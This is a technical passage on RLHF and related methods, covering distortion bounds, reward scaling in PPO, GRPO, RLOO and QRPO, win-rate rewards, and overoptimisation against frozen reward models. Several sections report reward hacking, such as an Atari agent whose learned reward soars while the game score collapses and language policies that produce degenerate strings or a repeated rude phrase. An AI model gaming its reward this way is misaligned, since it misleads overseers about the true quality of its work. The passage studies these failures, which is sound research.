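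Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average value a policy can lose because people value responses differently. They assume that each person values every response between 0 and 1 and chooses y₁ over y₂ with probability σ(η(u(y₁) − u(y₂))), where u(y) is the person's value for response y. The temperature η controls how reliably people choose the response they value more. If someone chooses a response they value at 0 over one they value at 1 in 1% of comparisons, η is about 4.6.

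The distortion of a training method is the ratio

best average value of any allowed policy / average value of the trained policy,

taken for the worst possible population, with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 means no loss. The allowed policies are those within a fixed KL divergence of the reference model, which has the same effect as a suitable KL penalty. The bounds use the quantity

D(η) = (η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

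which is 2.34 at η = 4.6 and close to η/2 when η is large.

| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least D(η) | At least D(η) |
| Nash learning | D(η) | D(η) |
| RLHF and DPO | Above D(η), at least about η when η is large, and at most D(η)² | Can grow exponentially with η, or have no bound, depending on the sampled pairs |

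Some loss is unavoidable because the logistic curve flattens, so strong preferences affect choices less than in proportion to their size. Suppose 19% of people value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the other 81% value A at 0 and the rest at 0.1. At η = 4.6, the minority chooses A over another response 99% of the time, and the majority chooses the other response 61% of the time. Across the whole group, every pair of responses then splits about evenly. No method can tell A from the rest using these comparisons, although A's average value is 0.19 and theirs is 0.08.

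RLHF can do much worse if the corpus contains many responses that the policy can't produce. The next example adapts the one in the proof by Gölz and colleagues, with η = 4.6.

| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to 95% of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Value to 5% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average value | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Share who prefer it to C | 4.8% | 5.9% | – |

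In an example with three responses, A, B and C, C is by far the best, but the reference model almost never writes it and the KL limit stops the policy from making it common, so the policy can only choose between A and B. People prefer A to B 68% of the time. But if C appears in the corpus 100 times as often as either, nearly all the comparisons involving A or B are against C. B does slightly better against C than A does, so the reward model gives B the higher score. The policy then chooses B and loses almost three quarters of the value it could have had.

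The loss grows quickly with η. At η = 10, if A is worth 0.1 to the majority and 0.02% of people favour B, A is worth about 500 times as much as B on average. B can still get the higher score, but only if C appears more than 20,000 times as often as the others. Many near-copies of C would have the same effect. A loss this extreme therefore requires a corpus very unlike the reference model's writing. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the corpus comes from the reference model. The only lower bound they know for that case is the one that applies without a KL limit.

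The loss has no bound, even for a fixed η, if the choice of one response in a pair affects which response it is compared with. Suppose a corpus almost always compares each response with its neighbours in a long chain, and every such comparison splits evenly. The fitted scores are then equal along the chain. But a comparison can split evenly when one response has twice the average value of the other, as in the example with 19% of people. With suitable responses in between, these differences multiply, so the response at one end can be worth a tiny fraction of the response at the other. A slight change in the win rates is then enough to give the worse one the higher score.

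Nash learning from human feedback avoids these larger losses while using the same comparisons. It predicts how often people prefer one response to another, rather than scoring each response, and looks for a policy that wins at least half the time, on average, against every other allowed policy. In the example with three responses, it would use the 68% preference for A over B and choose A. Because the policy must do this well even against the most valuable allowed policy, its distortion can't exceed D(η), whichever pairs the corpus contains.

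At η = 4.6, then, the labels account for a worst-case distortion of 2.34, and any further distortion comes from turning them into a single score for each response. Even the unavoidable 2.34 depends on having only one comparison per person. Halpern and colleagues review results showing that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons from each person are enough to work out how preferences vary across the population. Having people choose the best of three responses can also provide enough information, and the time a person takes to decide may indicate how strongly they feel. A developer who records which labels came from the same person may therefore recover some information about the strength of preferences without asking for numerical ratings.

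Typical losses may be far smaller than these bounds. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) reports an experiment that used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as their true values and simulated one comparison from each person in the training set. The simulated choices had no noise, so η was infinite and the theory gave no guarantee. The researchers measured distortion separately for six overlapping groups, such as people with children and people who work from home, and reported the worst group. Nash learning had a distortion of 1.28, while a version that could serve different groups different coffees had 1.08. Serving all four coffees equally often, with no training, gave 1.12. Nash learning raised average value across the whole population but lowered it for several groups. The experiment did not include RLHF, and choosing among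 four coffees is much simpler than choosing among the responses a language model can write.

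## Passing the scores to reinforcement learning: scale and stability

Whether a reward gap of the wrong size does harm depends on how a developer uses the scores. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so scores of 1, 2 and 3 lead to the same choice as scores of 1, 2 and 300. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always optimal for best-of-n.

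Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that a reward model only needs to preserve the order of the true rewards, because an increasing transformation doesn't change which response is best. This is right for choosing among finished responses and for a policy that could put all its probability on the best response to every prompt, but wrong for a policy trained with a KL penalty.

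Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give either of two responses, and β = 0.5. If the better response scores 1 higher, the best policy gives it 88% of the probability. If it scores 2 higher, the best policy gives it 98%, the same as for a gap of 1 with β = 0.25. The sizes of the gaps between scores also matter when the ranking stays the same. With β = 0.5 and three responses that are equally likely under the reference model, scores of 0, 1 and 2 give the middle response 12% of the probability, while 0, 1.9 and 2 give it 45%.

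Size affects the pace of training too. Policy-gradient methods, a family that includes PPO, move the policy's weights in the direction

E[(r(x, y) − b(x)) · ∇ log π(y|x)],

where the average is over the policy's own responses and ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction that raises the probability of response y fastest. The baseline b(x) is any number that doesn't depend on the response. If a prompt has only two possible responses and the better one has probability p, raising its log-odds increases the expected reward at a rate of p(1 − p) times the reward gap. A gap of 0.01 gives a slope one hundredth as steep as a gap of 1.

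Subtracting a baseline is a form of reward centring. It doesn't change the average update, but it reduces noise when that average is estimated from a few samples. If two sampled responses score 101 and 102, an update with no baseline pushes the policy strongly and almost equally towards both. Subtracting 101.5 leaves −0.5 and 0.5, so the update favours the higher-scoring response. Comparison labels don't determine the overall level of each prompt's scores, so centring loses no information from the labels.

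### Setting an arbitrary scale

Centring the scores does not fix their scale. Christiano and colleagues therefore normalised the rewards to a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation. They also trained several reward models on different samples of the labels and normalised each one before averaging, so that a model with larger scores would not dominate the average. Ibarz and colleagues renormalised every 100,000 steps, to a standard deviation of 0.05 over the labelled clips. They found this value by experiment and called it important for stability, because deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the scale of rewards.

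Ziegler and colleagues set the reward's variance to 1 on the starting model's samples to keep the scale consistent throughout training. This matters most when a developer retrains the reward model along the way. Each new version has its own arbitrary scale, so without normalisation the KL penalty would become stronger or weaker at every retraining.

Dividing every score by the same number preserves the relative sizes of gaps on different prompts. But the spread measured across a whole corpus includes arbitrary differences between the prompts' average scores. Suppose scores vary with a standard deviation of 1 within each prompt, while the prompts' averages vary with a standard deviation of 3. The overall standard deviation is then √10, or about 3.2. Dividing by it shrinks every useful gap to about a third of its size, which has the same effect as roughly tripling β. Subtracting each prompt's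 average before measuring the spread avoids the problem.

Ziegler and colleagues also found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the starting model. In some experiments they therefore set a target KL divergence and adjusted β automatically, by up to 2% at a time, raising it when the policy was too far from the starting model and lowering it when the policy was too close. The overall scale of the rewards then matters much less, because doubling every reward eventually doubles β as well, but the relative sizes of reward gaps on different prompts still matter.

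### Dividing by each prompt's own spread

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) discards those relative sizes. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of G responses and the reward model scores them. Each response then gets an advantage,

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G),

and training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The KL penalty enters as a separate term, so the division doesn't affect it.

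If three responses to a medical prompt score 0 and a fourth scores 100, the standard deviation is 43.3. If three responses to a spelling prompt score 0 and a fourth scores 0.2, it is 0.087. In both cases, GRPO gives each poor response an advantage of −0.58 and the good one an advantage of 1.73. The reward model may have learned from careful price labels that the medical improvement is worth 500 times as much, but GRPO gives both prompts equal weight. At any given step, this is equivalent to training each prompt with its own β, equal to the nominal β times the standard deviation of that prompt's scores. The penalty is therefore weakest, relative to the value of the improvement, on prompts where the improvement matters least.

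GRPO preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between scores within a prompt. If three responses score 0, 1 and 10, the middle one gets an advantage of −0.59, but if they score 0, 9 and 10, it gets 0.59.

The loss is smaller in mathematics, where GRPO first became popular, because a program marks every answer 0 or 1 and the units are the same everywhere. The division still weights prompts by difficulty. If only one of eight answers is correct, it gets an advantage of 2.65, whereas if four are correct, each gets 1.

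Some related methods leave out the division. Dr. GRPO, a variant that *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) uses as a baseline for long-form writing, only subtracts the group's mean. RLOO, short for "REINFORCE leave-one-out", subtracts the average score of the other responses in the group. In the example above, RLOO gives the good medical response an advantage of 100 and the correctly spelled one 0.2, so the 500-fold difference remains.

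The drawback is that a few prompts with very large scores can dominate an update. This helps if the scores are right but does harm if the reward model has exaggerated them. A compromise is to subtract each prompt's mean score and then divide by the spread over the whole batch, which stabilises the overall scale without making every prompt count equally.

### Accurate scores that are too close together

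Without the division, training can be slow even if the reward model ranks every response correctly. Razin and colleagues define reward variance as the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt, which equals half the average squared gap between two such responses. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

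Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises the minimum time tenfold. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score. When the variance is low, the gradient and the higher derivatives are small, so the gradient can't grow quickly once training starts.

Accuracy doesn't appear in the bound. Training the policy can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model if the model gives nearly the same score to all the policy's likely responses, and it can be fast with an almost completely inaccurate one that scores one good response far above everything else. The proof that both can happen uses a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response.

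Rescaling can increase the variance of a reward model's scores, since multiplying them all by 10 multiplies their variance by 100. Razin and colleagues ruled out scale as an explanation for their results by putting all their reward models on a common scale. The remaining differences in variance depend on which texts a reward model separates. For example, a reward model might score fluent text far above gibberish but give all fluent answers about the same score. If the policy writes only fluent answers, their scores will have low variance.

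To test the theory, they treated the scores of an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true rewards. They labelled comparisons with it and trained five reward models, varying the share of prompts whose responses came from the starting policy, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. The remaining responses came from UltraFeedback, a public corpus of text from other models. They also made a version of ArmoRM that kept its exact ranking but squeezed the scores together.

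| Source of the reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with 100% policy responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained with 50% policy responses | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained with 0% policy responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

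Training on the squeezed version raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on a learned reward model could work better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the gains from learned reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse.

After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses, and 0.94 with the average of variance and overall accuracy. These figures come from only a few reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate but slow. They note that accuracy doesn't always correlate negatively with the gain.

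The experiment is also relevant to the choice of corpus, because it varied which models wrote the responses but used the same scorer to label them. Replacing other models' responses with the starting policy's own doubled the reward variance and raised accuracy on the policy's responses by 7 points. Accuracy on the corpus responses fell by 13 points, so choosing a reward model by its accuracy on those would have selected the one less accurate on the policy's responses.

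High variance speeds up training towards whatever the reward model favours, good or bad. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest rise in its own score but not in the true reward. Low variance can also be correct, because training should not change a policy's answers to a prompt much if they are all about equally good.

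### Reshaping the scores

A log-sigmoid transform limits the influence of very high scores. It replaces the score r(x, y) with

log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)),

where y_ref is a reference response to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the logarithm of the chance that a labeller would prefer y to the reference. Subtracting the reference's score also centres the rewards, which is essential here because the transform treats high and low scores differently.

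With β = 0.5 and no transform, a response that scores 3 points higher than another gets e^6, or about 400, times the weight in the best policy. With the transform, raising a response from 3 points below the reference to level with it multiplies its weight by 111, but raising it from 3 points above to 6 points above multiplies its weight by only 1.1. Training therefore concentrates on fixing poor responses. This is sensible if very high scores are mostly errors, or reflect only how consistently people agreed. It would be a mistake with an accurate price-trained reward model, because an improvement worth $100 would count barely more than one worth $6.

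Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, use a more drastic transform to solve a different problem. DPO needs pairs of responses to cancel the unknown quantity Z(x). If Z(x) were known, the policy could learn from a single response and its score by fitting

β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) = r(x, y) − β · log Z(x)

with squared error. Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses, and rare responses with very high scores dominate that average. For normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 1 and β = 0.1, Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate would take about 10^40 samples.

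Their method, QRPO, replaces each score with its quantile, which is the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. For the reference model's own responses, quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the original scores looked like, so Z is the same for every prompt:

Z = β · (e^(1/β) − 1).

At β = 0.1, Z is about 2,200. The target probability of a response at the top of the reference distribution is then 10 times its original probability, compared with 3.7 times at the 90th percentile and 0.07 times at the median.

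Matrenok and colleagues describe QRPO as learning from absolute rewards because it needs only one response at a time. But QRPO converts each reward to a quantile, which depends only on rank, so the original units are lost both within and across prompts. For example, the best medical answer and the best-spelled answer get the same target. They also show that the ideal QRPO policy approximates best-of-n sampling, which also uses only the order of the rewards, with n = 1/β + 1, or 11 at β = 0.1.

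The researchers compared QRPO with DPO and with REBEL, which fits the exact difference between two responses' scores. They trained 225 models with each method to find good settings. For chat, all three methods learned from ArmoRM's scores. For code, the reward was the share of tests that a solution to a LeetCode problem passed. The chat figures below are length-adjusted win rates on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, and the code figures are the average share of tests passed.

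| Method | What it keeps of the scores | Llama, Magpie-Air data | Llama, UltraFeedback data | Mistral, Magpie-Air data | Mistral, UltraFeedback data | Llama, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Which response won | 47.7% | 39.4% | 42.1% | 38.8% | 30.2% |
| REBEL | The exact difference | 46.3% | 39.5% | 40.7% | 31.5% | 26.1% |
| QRPO | The quantile | 50.6% | 49.8% | 44.4% | 38.8% | 32.7% |

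QRPO did best or tied for best throughout, but its advantage in chat can't come from finely graded scores. The best models trained on Magpie-Air estimated the quantile from a single reference response per prompt, so the estimate could only be 0 or 1. The best models trained on UltraFeedback used three reference responses per prompt.

REBEL, which kept the sizes of the gaps, generally did no better than DPO, even when ArmoRM scored the two Llama models. Whitfill and Slocum, by contrast, found that exact differences raised the true reward by about half. One possible reason is that their scorer was trained on prices, whereas ArmoRM had no such labels to put its gaps on a common scale across prompts.

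The sizes did carry some useful information. ArmoRM's training had corrected for the tendency to favour long answers. In the models that Matrenok and colleagues examined, DPO's implied rewards still rose with length, while those of QRPO and REBEL did not. The researchers suspect that turning the scores into winners and losers brought the bias back.

### Win rates as rewards

Dividing by the spread solves the problem of low reward variance but can amplify noise. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied image generators, whose outputs for the same prompt often get nearly identical scores. Under GRPO, scores of 0.700, 0.701, 0.702 and 0.703 have the same effect as scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, although differences of 0.001 may be pure noise. The paper calls this an "illusory advantage".

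Their remedy is to compare every pair of images in the group and use each image's win rate as its reward. They tested it on the image generator FLUX.1-dev with 5,000 training prompts and groups of eight. When they trained on scores from the reward model HPSv2, the images became badly oversaturated around step 160 while the scores kept rising. Training on scores from another reward model, UnifiedReward, gradually made the images unnaturally dark. Training on win rates caused neither problem.

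| Reward used in training | Score on UniGenBench, a test of following prompts |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.3 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 |
| Win rates calculated from UnifiedReward scores | 64.3 |
| Win rates from a judge that compares images directly | 69.5 |

Converting the same scores into win rates added only 0.7 of the 5.8 points gained over training on the scores themselves, and the rest came with a switch to a different judge. But the conversion greatly reduced the drift towards dark images, which is better evidence than the gain in points that the form of the reward affects stability.

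The larger spread of rewards within each group, which Wang and colleagues also point to, follows largely from how win rates are calculated. If eight images have eight different scores, the win rates calculated from those scores are always 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.33, however close the scores were. Even deciding every pair by coin toss would produce a spread of about 0.19. GRPO then divides by the spread, whatever its size, so a group of equally good images can still cause a full-sized update.

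Win rates do limit the effect of outliers. In a group of eight, one very high score can have an advantage of 2.65, while the top win rate calculated from single scores gives 1.53. The policy so gains less from pushing one score far above the rest, which may be why the drift eased. Wang and colleagues argue that shrinking the advantages would only slow the drift. But all their baselines kept the division, so the experiments don't show whether dropping it would have worked as well.

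Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) made almost the same change for language models in *GOPO*. Their method ranks the responses in a group by score and assigns evenly spaced advantages, from 2 for the best to −2 for the worst. Apart from a constant factor, these are the advantages GRPO would give to win rates calculated from the scores. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on summaries, chat and instruction following. GPT-5 compared the summaries and chat responses with those from ordinary GRPO, and a program marked the instruction-following test.

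The policies trained on ranks usually won more than half the comparisons, with win rates up to about 60%. The improvement was clearer for summaries than for chat, where several win rates were below 50%. The policies trained on ranks also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps. Larger updates may explain part of this speed. With groups of eight, the ranked advantages are about 1.3 times as large as GRPO's on average, and the researchers acknowledge that the policy moves away from the reference model faster. Running GRPO with a higher learning rate would help show how much of the speedup comes from update size.

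*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares three kinds of reward for a language model trained with GRPO. The most effective was a judge model's win-or-lose verdict on each response against a fixed "anchor" response to the same prompt. The two texts appeared in the same order throughout a group, so any preference for one position cancelled when GRPO subtracted the group's mean. Scoring each response separately, which squeezed each group's scores into about a quarter of the available range, worked less well. So did using the judge's confidence as the reward. The judge was nearly certain even when the responses differed little or not at all in quality, so confidence is a poor substitute for a cardinal label.

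These studies use "stable" and "better" to mean different things:

| Source | Change tested | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Razin and colleagues | Reward models with more or less variance | Gain in true reward for a given amount of training |
| Wang and colleagues | Win rates instead of scores, for images | Spread of rewards within a group, visible faults in images |
| Choi and colleagues | Ranks instead of standardised scores | Win rates over GRPO, steps needed to reach a given reward |
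| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Verdicts instead of scores or confidence | Share of the reward range in use, saturation of the reward |

None of them tests whether the policy makes the right trade-offs between prompts, which is where cardinal labels should help most. Win rates can't help with these trade-offs, because the best response to each prompt scores close to 1 whether it is slightly or vastly better than the others.

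Comparing every pair also takes more computing. For groups of eight images, Wang and colleagues' reward calculations took 7 seconds per step instead of 3, and for groups of 16 they took 22 seconds instead of 5. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) reduces the number of comparisons by splitting each group into random pairs. For a group of eight, judging each of these pairs in both orders takes 8 calls, whereas judging every pair once takes 28. *IRPM* (2026) trains a reward model on comparisons but has it score responses one at a time, to avoid the extra computing that pairwise judging requires during reinforcement learning.

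A reward model can learn from pairs and still use the size of the difference between their labels. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) compare training a scorer to predict each numerical label directly with training it to predict the difference between two labels for the same prompt. Taking differences cancels anything that shifts all of a prompt's labels by the same amount, such as a generous rater. But the differences can be noisier when a corpus rarely contains both good and bad responses to the same prompt. The researchers prove that, for scorers that are linear in known features, neither approach is always better.

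They also trained simple scorers on 800 prompts, using scores from three existing reward models as labels. With at least 64 labelled responses per prompt, predicting differences led to significantly better choices among responses to new prompts. With 512, the average loss from not choosing the best response fell by 10% to 24%. Few human-labelled datasets have close to 64 responses per prompt. The test only involved choosing responses, so it doesn't show whether a policy trained on the learned differences would benefit from their sizes.

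## Training a policy against a frozen reward model

A frozen reward model gives the same response the same score throughout training, so a response it overrates keeps earning too much reward. The first experiments on this problem used games and simulated robots, where researchers could compare the learned score with the true one.

### Robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues normally gathered comparisons throughout training. In one variant, they gathered them only at the start, when the agent still moved at random, and trained the agent against the resulting reward model. A program generated the labels from the true reward, 700 for each robotics task and 5,000 for each Atari game.

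These agents did poorly. The researchers explained that an agent meets new situations as it learns, so a reward model trained on early clips captures only part of the true reward, and maximising that part can lead to bizarre behaviour. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and endlessly repeated the same rally. Clips of random play probably show many missed balls and few winning shots, so the reward model learns more from them about defending than scoring.

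Ibarz and colleagues tried freezing much better reward models. For each of nine games, they took the reward model from their most successful run and trained a new agent from scratch on the frozen model. These models had learned from labels on everything from early attempts to skilled play. The new agents did not do significantly better than the originals in any game, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the learned reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed.

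In Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, the learned reward had closely matched the true score on the original agent's play. The new agent presumably reached situations that never appeared in the original agent's clips. A reward model can therefore match the true score on one policy's behaviour and still fail when a different policy trains against it.

### Old and fresh labels for a language model

Ziegler and colleagues compared the two approaches on text. They trained one policy against a reward model that they kept updating with labels on the policy's latest outputs, and the other against a reward model trained only on labels for the starting model's outputs. Both reward models used the same number of labels. For each task, labellers then compared the two policies' outputs on 1,024 texts.

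| Task | Labels | Policy with fresh labels preferred | Policy with old labels preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a story cheerfully | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Continue a story with vivid description | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| Summarise a Reddit post (TL;DR) | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| Summarise a news article | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

Old labels were as good as fresh ones for style but not for summaries. The paper gives the size of the difference on TL;DR as 71% in its introduction but 64% in its results. According to the introduction, the policy with old labels often wrote inaccurate summaries.

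The researchers also scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures overlap with human-written references. Fresh labels averaged 28.7 on news articles and old ones 25.6, but the scores on TL;DR were almost equal. The researchers warn that even the gap on news articles may be largely noise, because training runs vary and they lacked the resources to repeat them. The human judgements have the same weakness. On TL;DR, judges preferred a policy trained with 30,000 fresh labels to one trained with 60,000 by 60% to 40%, though the extra labels are unlikely to have done any harm. A result of 64% to 36% isn't much larger than that, although it helps that the results on both summary datasets point the same way.

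Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the style tasks differed because they need very little data. A pretrained language model already represents sentiment well enough to classify it after a few labelled examples, so 5,000 comparisons are plenty.

The policy also had to change more to write summaries. The starting model already wrote some cheerful sentences, and training only had to make them more common. But the starting model copied a post's first three words in only 1.3% of its TL;DR summaries, compared with 28.3% for the policy trained with fresh labels. For news articles, the figures were 10.4% and 77.6%. A corpus drawn from the starting model therefore had few examples of the copying that training came to favour. The summaries were also longer, at up to 75 tokens instead of 24, which gave the policy more chances to make errors that were absent from the reward model's training data.

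### Whether the KL penalty explains the difference

*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI's next paper on summaries, reported good results from policies each trained against a frozen reward model. In a forum post, *on learning to summarize*, the blogger nostalgebraist asked how this fit with the failures of 2017. One commenter answered that the 2017 method lacked a KL penalty to stop the policy from overfitting to the reward model, which seemed a sufficient explanation. The commenter also guessed, more tentatively, that larger reward models generalise better.

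Another commenter objected that the original work did have a penalty, but was thinking of the 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues. After clearing that up, the two agreed that the penalty couldn't explain why the 2020 summaries were better than the 2019 ones, since both projects used one. They attributed the improvement to better labels and larger models.

The 2017 paper did not use a KL penalty, and neither did Ibarz and colleagues. Adding one would not have fixed the 2017 agents, because the penalty keeps a policy close to its starting policy, and theirs moved at random. A robot can't learn to walk while its movements stay close to random. A KL penalty is useful when the starting policy is already competent, as a pretrained language model is, because a good policy then exists close to it.

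With language models, removing the penalty does cause failures. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy to score highly on a sentiment classifier without the penalty, it wrote almost the same string of disconnected words after different prompts. nostalgebraist describes a similar case from the 2020 paper, in which a policy optimised too hard for the reward model's score kept ending its summaries with the same rude phrase.

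Developers now mostly use a small, fixed β, according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, and many recipes for training reasoning with checkable rewards leave the penalty out. Leaving it out makes sense there because a program that checks answers doesn't become less accurate as the policy's writing changes.

### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the decline in detail in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. People can't label enough text to track true quality throughout training, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labelled a set of comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and recorded how the gold score changed.

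Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model. The change in gold score followed two simple curves:

- for best-of-n sampling, R(d) = d · (a − b·d)
- for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. The gold score improves faster at first when a is larger and declines earlier when b is larger. It peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = e^(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, for example, reinforcement learning reaches its best gold score, 1.36, at a KL divergence of 7.4. By a divergence of 55, it has lost the whole gain, although the smaller reward model's score has kept rising.

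Larger reward models and more labels raised the peak gold score, but a stronger KL penalty did not. Policies at the same distance from the starting model had about the same gold score with or without a penalty, so the penalty acted much like stopping training early.

The gold model makes the experiment affordable but simplifies it by giving consistent labels. People disagree, make mistakes and reward things such as copying, and a policy can exploit those weaknesses while its gold score keeps rising.

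Ackermann and colleagues repeated the design in 2025. They began with a toy problem in which the policy picks a point on a plane, the true reward is a surface with many hills, and the reward model is a network with only four hidden units. The true reward improved at first, then fell as the policy moved away from its starting region and the reward model became worse at ranking pairs of the policy's own choices.

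Their experiments with language models suggest that ordinary training can also stop too early. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on TL;DR against a frozen reward model, using an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model as the gold standard. The policy beat the human-written reference summaries 59.6% of the time. In another run with the same frozen reward model, they measured the KL penalty from the partly trained policy instead of the starting model, which raised the figure to 67.5%. Evidently, the reward model could improve the policy further than the usual penalty allowed. Each figure comes from a single run.

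A very weak penalty carries the opposite risk, as Chi and colleagues found with their frozen discriminator. The position of the peak depends on the reward model, the task and the scale of the scores, so a developer can't assume that a KL divergence that was safe in one project will be safe in the next.

### Why unlimited old labels may not help

Ackermann and colleagues argue that more labels on the starting model's responses would not cure overoptimisation if the reward model can't represent human judgement exactly. The reward model would still learn the best fit for those responses. That fit gives the wrong rewards once the policy has changed, so training may settle on a worse policy however long it runs.

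Suppose quality depends only on length, and the true reward for a response of L words is −((L − 200)/100)², so the ideal length is 200 words. The reward model can learn only a straight line, and the starting model writes between 50 and 150 words. Longer responses are better in that range, so the best line rises by about 2 points per 100 words. It predicts a score 6 points higher at 400 words than at 100, but the true reward is 3 points lower. Even a billion more comparisons in that range would not change the line. If the starting model instead wrote between 350 and 450 words, the best line would fall by about 4 points per 100 words.

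The example depends on the reward model being a straight line. A model that could learn the curve would find it from the short responses alone, given enough labels. Large reward models are far more flexible than a line, so their main problem may be that a finite corpus has too few examples of what the policy now writes. Labelling more responses of the same kind as before helps with that, but slowly if the relevant ones are rare.

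### Coverage

Researchers use the term coverage for how well a corpus represents the responses a policy might give. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, measure it by the largest value of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x), assuming that the corpus comes from the reference model. A ratio of 1,000 means the policy gives some response 1,000 times as often as the corpus does. If the reward model's mean squared error on the corpus is ε, the value lost by the trained policy is at most proportional to

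(largest ratio) · √ε.

DPO and RLHF differ in which policies this ratio has to cover, and for DPO it has to cover every possible policy. Suppose the corpus contains responses A and B but never C, and the reference model gives A and B half the time each. DPO's loss depends only on how the policy changes the probability of A relative to B. A policy that gives A and B 10% of the time each and C 80% of the time therefore has the same loss as the reference model, and no training example penalizes C.

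In RLHF, the policy samples its own responses, so it would produce C during training and pay the KL penalty for it. This keeps the policy within a limited distance of the reference model. If all scores lie between −R and R, the trained policy can't do worse on the penalised objective than the reference model, which pays no penalty. Their average scores differ by at most 2R, so

KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R/β.

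The ratio only has to cover policies within that distance, so the guarantee for RLHF is at least as strong as the one for DPO and can be much stronger. The RLHF guarantee requires bounded scores. Comparison labels alone don't ensure that, but developers commonly clip or normalise the scores.

The guarantee can still be very loose. With scores between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the limit on the KL divergence is 20. Under the formula for the best policy, that policy can then give a response up to e^20 (about 485 million) times as often as the reference model does. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded KL divergence can allow errors to grow exponentially.

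A corpus can also cover a response that it doesn't contain. Song and colleagues analyse a case in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If those features vary enough across the corpus, training can recover the weights and raise the probability of an excellent response that isn't in the corpus, even while lowering the probability of every response in it. This may be why a reward model trained on a mathematics forum can judge ordinary conversation.

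Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, replace the largest ratio with a kind of average. They assume rewards between 0 and 1 and bound the gap between a policy's measured performance and its true performance by the sum of three terms. The first comes from testing on a limited number of prompts and responses, and shrinks as that number grows. The second comes from clipping extreme values in the KL penalty. The third, the reward-shift term, is

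C · √ε, where C² is the average over the corpus of (policy frequency / corpus frequency)².

The proof rewrites the reward model's average error on the policy's responses as a weighted average over the corpus, then applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Suppose √ε is 0.05 and one kind of response makes up 1% of the corpus. If the policy gives that kind of response half the time, C is 5 and the error could be as large as 0.25. If the policy always gives it, C is 10 and the error could reach 0.5, half the scale. Testing the policy on more prompts does not reduce this term.

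The ratio covers prompts as well as responses. A policy that has barely changed can still get inaccurate scores if users ask about subjects missing from the labelled prompts. A developer can't calculate the bound exactly, because ε measures error against the true reward, which comparison labels don't reveal.

### Small average errors and large losses

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) study the same gap in terms of regret, meaning how much worse the trained policy is than the best one available. They prove that a sufficiently small average error guarantees low regret. But for any error threshold fixed in advance, there are realistic data distributions for which a reward model meets the threshold and still leads to a bad policy. Similar problems remain when training includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model.

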